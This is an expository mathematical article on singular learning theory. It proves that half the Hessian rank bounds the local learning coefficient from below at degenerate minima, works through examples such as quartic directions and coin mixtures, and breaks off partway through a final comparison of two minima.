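# The local learning coefficient and half the Hessian rank at degenerate minima

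## What the local learning coefficient and the Hessian rank measure

The local learning coefficient, λ, describes the shape of a loss function near one of its minima. It is the rate at which the volume of almost-optimal parameters shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss goes to zero. It belongs to singular learning theory, the branch of Bayesian statistics that deals with models, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same predictions. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) reviews this theory. The Hessian rank comes from ordinary calculus and is easier to compute. It counts the independent directions in which the loss curves upward at second order. Half the Hessian rank is the natural first guess at λ, and it is exactly right for one large, well-behaved class of minima.

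### The loss near a minimum

Take a model with d parameters, w = (w1, …, wd), and call d the parameter count. The population loss L(w) is the average loss over the whole distribution from which the data come, as opposed to the average over the finite sample that someone happened to collect. Fix a parameter w* at which L has a local minimum. The loss gap is

K(w) = L(w) − L(w*),

so K is zero at w* and nonnegative nearby. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and the model at w* reproduces the true distribution, K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the model, which is where the letter comes from.

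For example, suppose a regression model predicts w1x1 + w2x2 from two independent inputs with mean zero and variance one, and the labels are pure noise, so the best prediction is always zero. The average squared error is the noise variance plus w1² + w2². This error is smallest at w* = (0, 0), where it equals the noise variance. Subtracting that minimum gives K = w1² + w2².

The Hessian H is the d × d matrix of second derivatives of K at w*. Since the first derivatives vanish at a minimum, the Taylor expansion of K starts with the quadratic term ½vᵀHv, where v is the step away from w*. No eigenvalue of H can be negative, because a negative one would point towards lower loss. In the coordinates that the eigenvectors supply, the quadratic term becomes

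½(μ1v1² + … + μrvr²),

with every μ positive. The number r of nonzero eigenvalues is the Hessian rank. The other d − r coordinates do not appear at all, and they span the flat directions: those in which the second derivative of K at w* is zero. "Flat" is a statement about second derivatives only. K may still rise along a flat direction at higher order.

Researchers have long read r as the number of parameters that matter. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, treat it as a measure of effective dimension because it counts the directions in which a small step can change the loss substantially. They also relate it to David MacKay's older measure, the sum of μi/(μi + α) over all eigenvalues μi, where α is a positive cutoff. A direction adds nearly 1 to this sum when μi is far above α and nearly 0 when μi is far below it. No direction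 adds more than 1, and directions with μi = 0 add nothing, so the sum never exceeds r.

### The volume law

Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters near w* whose loss gap is below ε. If K is analytic (equal to its Taylor series near each point), then as ε goes to zero

V(ε) ≈ C ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some positive constant C. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. The whole number m, which is at least 1 and at most d, is the multiplicity; when m = 1 the logarithm disappears and the volume is a plain power of ε. In that case, dividing ε by 100 divides the volume by 100^λ. A small λ therefore means that a comparatively large volume of good parameters survives as the tolerance tightens. Algebraic geometers know the same quantity as the real log canonical threshold, and many proofs use an equivalent definition: the integral of K^s over a small neighbourhood of w* is finite for s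 above −λ and diverges at s = −λ.

A fixed ball around w* may contain other minima with the same loss, and the one with the smallest exponent dominates the low-loss volume in the ball. Muta and Imaizumi therefore compute the exponent on a ball and let the radius shrink to zero, which gives a value specific to w*.

Steepness has no effect on λ. Multiplying K by a million is equivalent to dividing ε by a million, which changes C but not the exponent. *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Murfet and Wei, 2023) gives a short argument that smooth changes of coordinates don't affect λ either. An invertible smooth map stretches volumes near w* by a factor between two positive constants, so the new V(ε) lies between two constant multiples of the old one, and both have the same λ and m. Such a map can change the Hessian's eigenvalues but not its rank at a minimum,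 which is one reason to compare λ with the rank rather than with any measure of sharpness.

### Why λ matters

λ is of practical interest because of its role in Bayesian statistics. The evidence near w* is the likelihood of n data points averaged over a neighbourhood of w*, weighted by the prior, and the local free energy is minus its logarithm. In classical theory, the free energy is nL_n(w*) + (d/2) log n plus a bounded remainder, where L_n is the average loss on the sample; this is the Bayesian information criterion. The general formula, which Lau and colleagues state for a neighbourhood of a single minimum, replaces d/2 with λ and gives nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a bounded remainder. The λ and m terms follow from the volume law. Leaving sampling noise aside, the evidence depends on the integral of exp(−nK), whose integrand is of order one where K is below 1/n and negligible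 where K is much larger. The integral therefore behaves like V(1/n), or n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1), and taking minus the logarithm gives λ log n − (m − 1) log log n. The formula requires a prior that is positive at w*, a technical bound on the fluctuations of the log-likelihood ratio, and no nearby minimum of equal loss with a smaller λ. Under these conditions, if two minima fit the data equally well, then for large enough n the posterior gives more weight to the neighbourhood of the one with the smaller λ.

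### Two cases with numbers

Return to the regression with K = w1² + w2². The parameters with K below ε fill a disc of radius √ε, so

V(ε) = πε.

The area is about 0.0314 at ε = 0.01 and about 0.000314 at ε = 0.0001, so dividing ε by 100 also divides the area by 100. Hence λ = 1 and m = 1. The Hessian is diagonal with entries 2 and 2, so its rank r is 2. Since d is also 2, λ, r/2 and d/2 all equal 1.

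The argument does not depend on the circle. If H has full rank, the region where the quadratic term is below ε is an ellipsoid with semi-axes √(2ε/μi). Its volume is a constant times ε^(d/2), and the eigenvalues affect only the constant. Cubic and higher terms don't change the exponent, because close enough to w* they are small compared with the quadratic term, and K stays between half of that term and twice it. Watanabe (2012, *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*) calls the situation regular when the minimum is unique and its Hessian has full rank, and proves that λ = d/2 and m = 1 there, so the classical formula is correct in this case.

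If we add a third input x3 that equals zero in every data point, with its own weight w3, then d becomes 3. K is still w1² + w2² because w3 has no effect on any prediction. If we restrict w3 to an interval of length 1 around zero, the parameters with K below ε form a cylinder of height 1 whose base is a disc of area πε. Its volume is again πε, so λ is still 1. The Hessian is diagonal with entries 2, 2 and 0, so r/2 is also 1, while d/2 is 3/2.

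The classical formula gives an exponent of 3/2 here, which would mean that a hundredfold cut in ε shrinks the volume a thousandfold. The volume actually shrinks a hundredfold. With a million data points, log n is about 13.8, so the classical penalty is 20.7 and the correct one is 13.8. The difference of 6.9 corresponds to a factor of 1,000 in the evidence.

K can be flat in some direction even when every weight affects the output. Suppose the model predicts (w1 + w2)x, where x has mean zero and variance one and the best prediction is still zero. Then K = (w1 + w2)², which depends only on the sum of the weights, so raising w1 and lowering w2 by the same amount leaves K unchanged. All four entries of the Hessian are 2, and its eigenvalues are 4 and 0, so its rank is 1. The region with K below ε is a strip of width √(2ε). Its area is proportional to √ε, which gives λ = 1/2, again half the rank.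 Halving the number of weights that affect the output would wrongly give λ = 1.

### Morse–Bott minima

These examples are instances of a general result. The zero set is the set of parameters near w* where K is zero. Where it is smooth, its codimension c is d minus its dimension. The zero set is a point in the first regression (c = 2), a line in three-dimensional space in the second (c = 2), and a line in the plane in the third (c = 1).

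Along a smooth zero set K does not change, so each of the d − c directions tangent to it at w* is flat. There may be other flat directions besides these. It follows that r is at most c. A Morse–Bott minimum is one where the two are equal: the zero set is smooth, and K is quadratic in every direction that leaves it. Lau and colleagues call models with such minima minimally singular, and they use a theorem known as the Morse–Bott lemma to put K into a standard form. Near w* there are smooth coordinates, c of them called y and the other d − c called x, in which

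K = y1² + … + yc².

The rest is the calculation for the cylinder. The condition K < ε confines y to a c-dimensional ball of radius √ε, whose volume is a constant times ε^(c/2), and leaves x free to range over the neighbourhood. Changing back to the original parameters alters only the constant. Therefore r = c, m = 1 and

λ = r/2 = c/2.

The coordinates in the lemma may have to be curved. Take K = (w1² + w2² − 1)², whose zero set is the unit circle, and let w* = (1, 0). The Hessian there has diagonal entries 8 and 0, so K is flat to second order in the vertical direction. A straight vertical step of length t leaves the circle and raises K to t⁴, while a path along the circle keeps K at zero. But λ depends on the volume of the region near w* where K is small. The full region where K is below ε is a ring of area 2π√ε when ε is below 1, and any short arc of it has area proportional to √ε. So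 λ = 1/2 = r/2, even though K grows as t⁴ along the straight line. Computing K along straight lines through w* therefore can't establish whether a minimum is Morse–Bott.

When a network fits its target exactly and the noise is Gaussian, K is proportional to the squared distance between the function at w and the function at w*. The Hessian rank is then the rank at w* of the first derivative of the map from parameters to functions. In *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, Graziani (2026) considers polynomial networks, whose functions are described by a finite list of coefficients, and assumes that this derivative has the same rank k at every parameter near w*. By the constant rank theorem, there are then local coordinates in which the function depends on exactly k coordinates, in a one-to-one way, so K lies between two constant multiples of the sum of their squares.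 This gives λ = k/2 and m = 1. The argument does not apply at some parameters, because the derivative has a lower rank there than at points arbitrarily close by.

Morse–Bott geometry also occurs in nonlinear networks that people study. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) lists exact values of λ for a small network that compresses six features into two dimensions. The network has a two-by-six weight matrix and six biases, for a total of 18 parameters. At one critical point of the loss, the columns of the matrix form a regular hexagon. Rotating the hexagon leaves the loss unchanged, so one of the 18 directions is free, and λ is half of the remaining 17, or 8.5. At another critical point, five columns form a pentagon, and the sixth column and its bias are also free to move. This adds three free directions to the rotation, leaving 14, so λ is 7.

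Half the Hessian rank never exceeds λ, as Muta and Imaizumi prove, but it can fall short. Each curved direction confines a parameter to a range proportional to √ε and so adds ½ to the exponent. Each direction along the zero set allows a range that does not depend on ε, and adds nothing. Half the rank can fall short of λ when a direction is flat only to second order and no change of coordinates removes the higher-order rise. If the two were always equal, counting nonzero eigenvalues would be a useful substitute for estimating λ, which is hard to obtain for a large trained network. Researchers currently estimate it by sampling parameters around w*, as Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025) do in *The Local Learning Coefficient*.

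## Why half the Hessian rank is a lower bound

At a local minimum of an analytic loss with d parameters and Hessian rank r,

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4.

The right-hand side equals (d + r)/4, the midpoint between r/2 and d/2. So λ is at least half the rank and at most halfway from there to half the parameter count. If a network has a million parameters and its Hessian has rank 10,000, then λ lies between 5,000 and 252,500, while half the parameter count is 500,000.

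Counting bits shows roughly where the halves and quarters come from. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang et al., 2024) interprets λ as the number of bits it takes to specify a parameter near w* that is closer to the truth by a factor of two. By the volume law, halving ε divides the volume by about 2^λ, so picking out the smaller region inside the larger one takes about λ bits. Each curved direction adds ½ to λ, or half a bit, while a direction along the zero set adds nothing. If K rises as the fourth power along a direction, halving ε shrinks the range of good values by a factor of 2^(1/4), which adds a quarter of a bit. The r curved directions therefore add r/2 bits in total, and the d − r flat directions add, on average, between zero and a quarter of a bit each.

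This calculation assumes that K is a sum of separate terms, one for each direction. K doesn't always have this form, because its Taylor expansion can contain terms such as uv², which mix a curved direction u with a flat direction v. The proof starts by finding coordinates that separate the two kinds of direction.

### The splitting lemma

The splitting lemma, a result in singularity theory due to René Thom, provides these coordinates. Place w* at the origin and rotate the axes so that they point along the eigenvectors of the Hessian. Write u for the r coordinates with positive eigenvalues μ1, …, μr, and v for the d − r flat ones. By the lemma, there are new smooth coordinates near w*, again called u and v, in which

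K = |u|² + g(v).

Here g is the residual function, which is nonnegative and whose Taylor series has no terms of order two or lower. Muta and Imaizumi give the following proof.

For each fixed small v, the derivatives of K with respect to u all vanish at the u where K is lowest. This gives a system of r equations in r unknowns. When v = 0, the solution is u = 0, and the matrix of the system's derivatives with respect to u is diagonal there, with entries μ1, …, μr, so it is invertible. By the implicit function theorem, the system still has a solution σ(v) for small v, and σ(v) varies smoothly with v.

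Next, measure u from the valley floor, which means replacing u by u − σ(v). The height of the floor is g(v) = K(σ(v), v). Taylor's formula in the shifted u has no linear term, because the derivatives vanish on the floor. Hence

K = g(v) + uᵀB(u, v)u,

where B is the integral of (1 − t) times the matrix of second derivatives in u, as t runs from 0 to 1 along the segment from the floor to the point. At the origin B is diagonal with entries μi/2. These are positive, so B stays positive definite nearby and has a square root that varies smoothly. Taking B^(1/2)u as the new u turns uᵀBu into |u|². At the origin this last change multiplies each u-coordinate by √(μi/2) and leaves v alone, so it is invertible in a small enough neighbourhood.

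The function g is nonnegative because g(v) is the value of K at a point near w*, and w* is a local minimum. The Hessian has no mixed entries between u and v in these axes, so differentiating the equations for σ(v) at v = 0 shows that the derivative of σ is zero there. The valley floor is therefore tangent to the flat directions at w*, and g has the same second-order part as K in those directions, which is zero.

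The mixed terms matter even in two dimensions. Take

K = u² + 2uv² + av⁴

for some constant a. The Hessian at the origin has diagonal entries 2 and 0 whatever a is. Setting the derivative in u to zero gives σ(v) = −v², and substituting this back gives g(v) = (a − 1)v⁴. If a = 2, the floor rises as v⁴. If a = 1, then K = (u + v²)² and the floor is level along the whole parabola u = −v², although K still rises as v⁴ along the straight line u = 0. If a = 0, the floor falls away as −v⁴ and the origin isn't a minimum at all, which nobody could tell from the Hessian.

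### The lower bound

Smooth changes of coordinates leave λ unchanged, so it is enough to find the exponent for |u|² + g(v) on a neighbourhood that is the product of a ball in u and a ball in v. Let A(ε) be the volume of the u with |u|² below ε, which is a constant times ε^(r/2). Let V_g(ε) be the volume of the v with g(v) below ε. If |u|² and g(v) are both below ε/2, then their sum is below ε. Conversely, if the sum is below ε then so is each term, since neither is negative. Therefore

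A(ε/2) V_g(ε/2) ≤ V(ε) ≤ A(ε) V_g(ε).

Write λ(g) for the exponent in the volume law for g. Both outer expressions behave like ε^(r/2 + λ(g)), with the same power of the logarithm, so

λ = r/2 + λ(g),

and the multiplicity m of K is the multiplicity of g.

The exponent λ(g) can't be negative, because V_g(ε) would then grow without limit as ε shrank. If g is identically zero, V_g(ε) is constant and λ(g) = 0. Otherwise, the zero set of g has zero volume because g is analytic, so V_g(ε) tends to zero. λ(g) must then be positive, because the logarithmic factor in the volume law never tends to zero. Therefore λ equals r/2 at Morse–Bott minima, where g is identically zero, and exceeds r/2 at every other minimum.

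The idea for the proof was around for some time before anyone wrote it out in full. Muta and Imaizumi credit a sketch in a footnote to an appendix by Wang and colleagues. *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* (Bushnaq, 2024), a forum post, treats the lower bound as a known result. When a reader asked where to find the proof, a commenter listed the same ingredients: invariance, the splitting lemma and additivity.

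Muta and Imaizumi prove rigorously that r ≤ 2λ. They don't compute λ(g), since they can drop g for the lower bound. In the new coordinates K is at least |u|², so the region where K is below ε lies inside the region where |u|² is below ε. Its volume therefore shrinks at least as fast, and its exponent is at least r/2. Their theorem holds at any local minimum of the expected loss, even if the model doesn't reproduce the true distribution there, so it also covers poor solutions where training might get stuck.

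Comparing K with its quadratic term doesn't prove the bound in general, because K = (u + v²)² is zero on a parabola where, away from the origin, u² is positive. A convexity argument works directly, without changing coordinates. Near w*, the second derivatives of K in the u directions stay above some μ > 0. If K is below ε at two values of u for the same v, then by convexity K at their midpoint is less than ε minus μ/8 times the squared distance between them. K is also at least zero there, because w* is a local minimum. The two values are therefore within √(8ε/μ) of each other, so for each v the values of u with K < ε fill a volume of at most a constant times ε^(r/2). Integrating over v gives V(ε) ≤ Cε^(r/2) for some constant C, and hence λ ≥ r/2. Higher-order terms can bend or further narrow the low-loss region, but they can't widen it in a curved direction.

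The inequality can be used both ways. A count of clearly positive eigenvalues gives a floor for λ, and a known value of λ gives a ceiling for the rank, which is hard to read off when the eigenvalues fade gradually towards zero. Muta and Imaizumi also use it to bound how many balls of radius τ it takes to cover the loss functions near a global minimum. The calculation first gives

(1 + 2L/(τ − ρ))^r,

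where L is a constant and ρ is a threshold, proportional to the square of the neighbourhood's radius, that τ must exceed. They then replace the exponent r with 2λ. Since 2λ is at least r, the new bound is valid but never tighter than the one it replaces. From it they derive a bound on the gap between true and training error. One term of that bound is proportional to √(λ/n), where n is the number of data points. Another is proportional to the square of the neighbourhood's radius and does not shrink as n grows.

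### The upper bound from the rank

The upper bound requires showing that g can't rise too steeply. Suppose g is not identically zero, and let P be the lowest-order part of its Taylor series, of order p. Along any direction where P is nonzero, g has the same sign as P close to the origin. If p were odd, then P(−v) = −P(v), so P, and therefore g, would be negative in some direction. But g is nonnegative, so p is even, and since the terms of order two and below vanish, p is at least 4.

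Hence g(v) ≤ C|v|⁴ near the origin for some constant C. Every v in the ball of radius (ε/C)^(1/4) then has g(v) at most ε. The flat directions number d − r, so the volume of this ball is a constant times ε^((d−r)/4). V_g(ε) is at least that large, up to a constant, and a larger volume means a smaller exponent:

λ(g) ≤ (d − r)/4.

Adding r/2 gives the upper bound on λ. The bound can't be improved without further information, because the loss gap (u + v²)² + v⁴ from the family above attains it. There g = v⁴, which is below ε when |v| is below ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

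Bushnaq proves the same upper bound without the splitting lemma. He starts from the integral of exp(−nK), which behaves like V(1/n), and keeps only the part over a box around w*. The box's sides are proportional to n^(−1/2) in the curved directions and n^(−1/4) in the flat ones. On this box, nK stays below a constant because the u² terms contribute n × n^(−1), the uv² terms n × n^(−1/2) × n^(−1/2), and the v⁴ terms n × n^(−1), all of which equal 1. The integral is therefore at least a constant times the box's volume, which is proportional to n^(−r/2 − (d−r)/4). Comparing this with n^(−λ) gives the bound.

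The post originally had a 3 in the denominator instead of a 4. Bushnaq credits Dmitry Vaintrob with the August 2024 correction. A cubic term in the flat directions would limit the box's sides to n^(−1/3) and give (d − r)/3, but a local minimum has no such term. Bushnaq wrote that he could not find the upper bound in the literature, but an equivalent bound for losses that are sums of squares was in print by 2017.

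If the Taylor series of g starts at order 2k, the same calculation with a ball of radius proportional to ε^(1/(2k)) gives

λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/(2k).

If g starts at order six, for instance, the quarter becomes a sixth. We can use this without computing σ(v). For each v, g(v) is the lowest value of K over nearby u, so it is at most the value of K at u = 0 in the original coordinates. We can therefore replace 2k with the order at which K rises along the straight flat directions. The resulting bound is valid but may be loose. For K = (w1² + w2² − 1)², whose zero set is a circle, the straight line gives λ ≤ 3/4, while the true value is 1/2.

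### The upper bound from the zero set

A different upper bound uses the codimension c of the zero set. Suppose the zero set is smooth near w*. For a parameter w close to w*, let p be the nearest point of the zero set. Both K and its first derivatives vanish at p, because p is a minimum as well. Taylor's formula along the segment from p to w then gives

K(w) ≤ C·(distance from w to the zero set)²,

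where C is half the largest second derivative of K in the neighbourhood. Every parameter within √(ε/C) of the zero set therefore has a loss gap of at most ε. These parameters form a tube around the zero set, with c directions of thickness proportional to √ε, so the volume of the tube is proportional to ε^(c/2). V(ε) is at least that large up to a constant, and so

λ ≤ c/2.

Together with the lower bound, this gives r ≤ 2λ ≤ c. If the zero set crosses itself or has a corner at w*, the argument still applies to any smooth piece that passes arbitrarily close to w*. Any neighbourhood of w* contains a tube around part of that piece, so λ at w* is at most half the piece's codimension.

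Which upper bound is tighter depends on how many of the flat directions lie along the zero set. If the zero set of the million-parameter network had dimension 900,000, then c would be 100,000 and λ could be at most 50,000, well below the 252,500 that follows from the rank. But the dimension of the zero set is harder to find than the rank, because the Hessian is zero both in directions along the zero set and in directions where K rises at fourth order.

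### How the inequality gets reversed

λ is at most d/2 and at most c/2. At a Morse–Bott minimum c = r, so someone who works only with such minima can write r in place of c and never get a wrong answer. That substitution easily leads to the false general claim that λ is at most r/2. At other minima, r/2 is a lower bound on λ and c/2 is an upper bound. The following loss gaps all have d = 2.

| Loss gap K | Minimum | r/2 | λ | c/2 | d/2 |
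|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (u + v²)² | (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (u + v²)² + v⁴ | (0, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| a⁴b² | a = 0, b = 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| s²(s² + t²) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Degeneracy does lower λ. Replacing u² + v² with (u + v²)² + v⁴ lowers λ from 1 to 3/4, but it lowers half the rank further, from 1 to 1/2. So λ ends up below half the parameter count and above half the rank. The reversed claim, that λ is at most half the rank, comes from remembering that λ falls but overlooking that it falls below half the parameter count, not half the rank.

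The loss gap a⁴b² comes from an example of Graziani's, a polynomial network with one input x and output b·a^p·x^p, where p is an integer of at least 2. If the best output is zero, K is proportional to b²a^(2p). Near a = 0 and b = 1, the zero set is the line a = 0, so c = 1. All second derivatives of K vanish at that point, so r = 0. The loss gap is below ε when |a| is below a constant times ε^(1/(2p)), which gives λ = 1/(2p). As p grows, λ approaches zero while c/2 stays at 1/2. Mistaking c for r would therefore make λ appear to fall below half the rank, although the rank is zero.

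It is also a mistake to compare the rank at one minimum with λ at another. The rank near w* can be higher than at w* but not lower, because a small enough step can make a zero eigenvalue positive but can't make a positive eigenvalue zero. For example, the zero set of K = s²(s² + t²) is the line s = 0. Where t ≠ 0 on this line, K behaves like t²s², so the rank is 1 and the minimum is Morse–Bott with λ = 1/2. At the origin the rank drops to 0, but λ is still 1/2. For t between ε^(1/4) and 1, the values of s with K < ε extend to roughly √ε/t. Integrating over t gives an area proportional to √ε log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

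λ itself can't jump in the same way. Any neighbourhood of w* contains small balls around the nearby minima in the zero set, so its low-loss volume is at least as large as theirs, and λ at w* is at most λ at those minima. If w′ is a Morse–Bott minimum of this kind, close enough to w*, then

r(w*)/2 ≤ λ(w*) ≤ λ(w′) = r(w′)/2.

So λ at w* really is at most half of a Hessian rank, namely the rank at w′.

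Graziani's theorem about polynomial networks has to be read with this in mind. It concerns the rank of the first derivative of the map from parameters to functions, which equals the Hessian rank here. He takes a parameter at which the architecture does not degenerate to a smaller one, and supposes that the rank r there is below its usual value k. He then proves that

λ ≤ (D + r)/4,

where D is the parameter count minus the dimension of the network's symmetry group. (He writes d for this number.) When k = D, as it is for networks whose typical functions determine the weights up to symmetry and finitely many choices, the right-hand side is below k/2. So λ falls below half the usual rank, but nothing in the theorem puts it below half the rank at the parameter itself. In fact (D + r)/4 is Bushnaq's upper bound with D in place of d. The substitution is legitimate because moving along a symmetry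 leaves the function unchanged and so costs no bits.

Estimates of λ can also fall below r/2, because they depend on the loss at a finite tolerance. Suppose K = u² + 10^(−8)v², with both parameters between −1 and 1. The Hessian has full rank, so λ = r/2 = 1. But at any ε between 10^(−8) and 1, v can take every value in its range, so the volume shrinks like √ε and the apparent exponent is 1/2. The exponent 1 appears only at tolerances below 10^(−8).

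### Conditions

These results assume that the loss is analytic. Muta and Imaizumi check that squared error and cross-entropy are analytic when the network is, as with tanh, sigmoid or GELU activations. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks, and their experiments with those networks do not clearly support it.

Without analyticity, the upper bound can fail. The function |w|³ has continuous second derivatives and rank 0 at the origin, but λ = 1/3, which is more than (d − r)/4 = 1/4. Equality can also hold at minima that are not Morse–Bott. If K = u² + exp(−1/v²), set to u² at v = 0, the residual function is not identically zero, but the volume is proportional to √ε divided by √(log 1/ε), so the exponent is exactly r/2. The lower bound holds in both examples because the convexity argument requires only continuous second derivatives and a local minimum at w*.

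The bound separately assumes that w* is a local minimum of the population loss. A Hessian with no negative eigenvalues doesn't guarantee this. For example, the Hessian of the loss u² + 2uv² has no negative eigenvalues at the origin, but the loss is negative at nearby points on the parabola u = −v². The volume of parameters with K below ε then doesn't shrink to zero as ε does, so there is no exponent to compare with the rank.

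In Bayesian applications, prior probability takes the place of volume. If the prior density near w* stays between two positive constants, as a Gaussian density does, the exponent does not change. If the density is zero at w*, the upper bounds can fail. With K = w² and the density |w| on the interval from −1 to 1, the probability that K is below ε is exactly ε, so the exponent is 1, which is above d/2 = 1/2. The lower bound fails only if the density is unbounded. With the same K and the density ¼|w|^(−1/2) on the same interval, the probability is ε^(1/4), so the exponent is 1/4, which is below r/2 = 1/2.

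## Minima with quartic directions

Half the Hessian rank can fall short of λ even with a single parameter. Take K = w^(2k), where k is a positive whole number. K is below ε when |w| is below ε^(1/(2k)), so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/(2k)) and

λ = 1/(2k).

For K(w) = w²ᵏ, λ is 1/(2k). When k = 1, half the Hessian rank is also 1/2. When k is larger, the second derivative at zero vanishes, so half the rank is 0, but λ is 1/4 for w⁴ and 1/6 for w⁶. λ is 0 only if K is zero everywhere near w = 0. At ε = 0.0001, the condition w² < ε keeps w within 0.01 of zero, w⁴ < ε keeps it within 0.1, and w⁶ < ε keeps it within about 0.22.

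High powers appear in K when a parameter enters the model as a power. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1, which blends two functions as w⁸f1 + (1 − w⁸)f2. If the target is f1, the minimum is at w = 1, where K is proportional to (1 − w⁸)². This is quadratic in w − 1 near the minimum, so λ = 1/2. If the target is f2, the minimum is at w = 0, K is proportional to w¹⁶, and λ = 1/16. They choose the identity for f1 and a random lookup table for f2. The lookup table takes far more bits to write down than the identity, but setting w to represent it takes fewer bits. So λ depends on how the model represents a function, and a low value doesn't mean that the function is simple.

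### One quadratic and one quartic direction

Suppose a regression model predicts w1x1 + w2²x2 from two independent inputs with mean zero and variance one, and the best prediction is zero. Then

K = w1² + w2⁴.

The Hessian at the origin has diagonal entries 2 and 0, so r = 1. In the region where K is below ε, w1 reaches √ε on either side of zero and w2 reaches ε^(1/4). For each w2 the allowed values of w1 form an interval of length 2√(ε − w2⁴). Integrating this length over w2, with w2 = ε^(1/4)t, gives

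V(ε) = 2ε^(3/4) ∫ √(1 − t⁴) dt ≈ 3.50 ε^(3/4),

where t runs from −1 to 1. Hence λ = 3/4 and m = 1, while r/2 = 1/2 and d/2 = 1.

| ε | Width in w1 | Width in w2 | V(ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.632 | 0.1106 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.0035 |

Dividing ε by 100 divides the area by 100^(3/4), or about 31.6. An exponent of r/2 would give a factor of 10, and d/2 would give 100. With a million data points, the penalty λ log n is 10.4. Using half the Hessian rank in place of λ would lower the penalty to 6.9 and overstate the evidence for this minimum by a factor of about 32.

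Algebraic geometers get the same exponent from a substitution that turns K into a power of one variable times a positive function. Here the substitution w1 = w2²t turns K into w2⁴(1 + t²) and the area element dw1 dw2 into w2² dw2 dt. The integral of K^s then contains |w2|^(4s+2), which has a finite integral near zero only if 4s + 2 > −1, or s > −3/4, so λ = 3/4. The fourth power in K alone would give 1/4, and the factor w2² from the area element raises this to 3/4.

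### Coins that differ only at second order

Statistical models often have quartic directions that nobody put there on purpose. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, tosses it twice and reports the number of heads. Both coins are fair, but the model has a separate parameter for each coin's probability of heads. Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, writes these probabilities as ½ + θ1 − θ2 and ½ + θ2 and finds

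K = θ1² + 8θ2⁴ + 8θ1²θ2² − 16θ1θ2³ + …

If θ1 = 0, one coin leans towards heads as much as the other leans towards tails, so the average number of heads stays the same. The chance of two heads and the chance of two tails each rise by θ2². Since K is quadratic in such changes of probability, K rises as θ2⁴. The mixed terms don't affect the exponent. Where K is below ε, θ1 is at most of order ε^(1/2) and θ2 of order ε^(1/4), so θ1θ2³ is at most of order ε^(5/4) and θ1²θ2² of order ε^(3/2), both much smaller than ε. Therefore λ = 3/4, as in the regression.

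Kurumadani also has a general result for models of rank d or d − 1 at every parameter that reproduces the true distribution. For these,

λ = (1 + (d − 1)k)/(2k),

where k is a positive whole number or infinity. (He writes m for k, which has nothing to do with the multiplicity.) The splitting lemma gives a short check. When r = d − 1, the residual function g depends on a single variable v. If g is not identically zero, it starts with a positive multiple of v^(2k), so its own exponent is 1/(2k) and

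λ = (d − 1)/2 + 1/(2k),

which is the same fraction written as a sum. A full-rank minimum corresponds to k = 1 and a Morse–Bott minimum of rank d − 1 to k = ∞. For rank d − 1 exactly, k is at least 2, so half the rank falls short by at most 1/4 however many parameters the model has.

With several flat directions the shortfall can be much larger. Kurumadani proves that

λ = r/2 + (d − r)/(2k)

if g starts at order 2k and its lowest-order part is positive in every flat direction. In that case g lies between two positive multiples of |v|^(2k), and the upper bound from the rank becomes an equality.

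He checks the condition without computing K. He expands the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of a data point's true probability to its probability under the model, in the parameters. Then he checks that no combination of its k-th order terms in the flat parameters equals a combination of its first derivatives in the curved ones. If two such combinations were equal, a term that looks quartic in K could vanish from g, as it does for (u + v²)².

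Kurumadani applies the theorem to a mixture of H coins with fixed positive proportions, each tossed at least twice, when all of them have the same true probability of heads. There are H parameters. To first order the data depend only on the coins' average probability of heads, so r = 1. At second order they also depend on the variance among the coins, which is zero only if all the coins agree. This variance is quadratic in the remaining H − 1 directions, and K rises as its square. Therefore

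λ = 1/2 + (H − 1)/4 = (H + 1)/4.

For nine coins, λ is 2.5, half the parameter count is 4.5, and half the Hessian rank is 0.5. Adding coins raises λ without limit but leaves half the rank at 0.5. Kurumadani notes that a mixture of Poisson distributions, which describe counts of random events, behaves the same way.

If the proportions are also free, the zero set is no longer a point. With two fair coins, it makes no difference how often each is picked, so the zero set is a line in a space of three parameters and c = 2. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, handles this case by holding the proportion fixed. Each fixed value near one half gives a two-parameter minimum with exponent 3/4, and the constant in front of ε^(3/4) varies smoothly with the proportion. Integrating over the proportion leaves the exponent at 3/4. More generally, he replaces d with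 the codimension to get

λ = r/2 + (c − r)/(2k).

The mixture has r/2 = 1/2, λ = 3/4, c/2 = 1 and d/2 = 3/2.

The formula does not apply directly where the proportion of one coin is zero, because the coefficient of the quartic term vanishes there. Near that point K behaves like u² + τ²v⁴, where τ is the proportion of that coin, v is its bias, and u is the deviation of the average probability of heads from one half. For a given τ, the allowed range of v is about ε^(1/4)/√τ, or the width of the neighbourhood if that is smaller. Integrating over τ still gives a constant times ε^(1/4), so λ remains 3/4.

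The loss can also rise at different orders along different flat directions. Kurumadani mentions θ1⁴ + θ2⁶ as a case outside his theorem, since its Hessian has rank 0. The variables are separate, so their contributions to λ add, giving λ = 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12.

### When the rank reverses the order of two minima

People who use the rank as a measure of complexity mostly want to compare minima, and might not mind if it gives values that are too low, provided the order is right. It need not be. Suppose two minima have the same loss and ten parameters each, with loss gaps

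K_A = w1⁴ + … + w10⁴ and K_B = w1².

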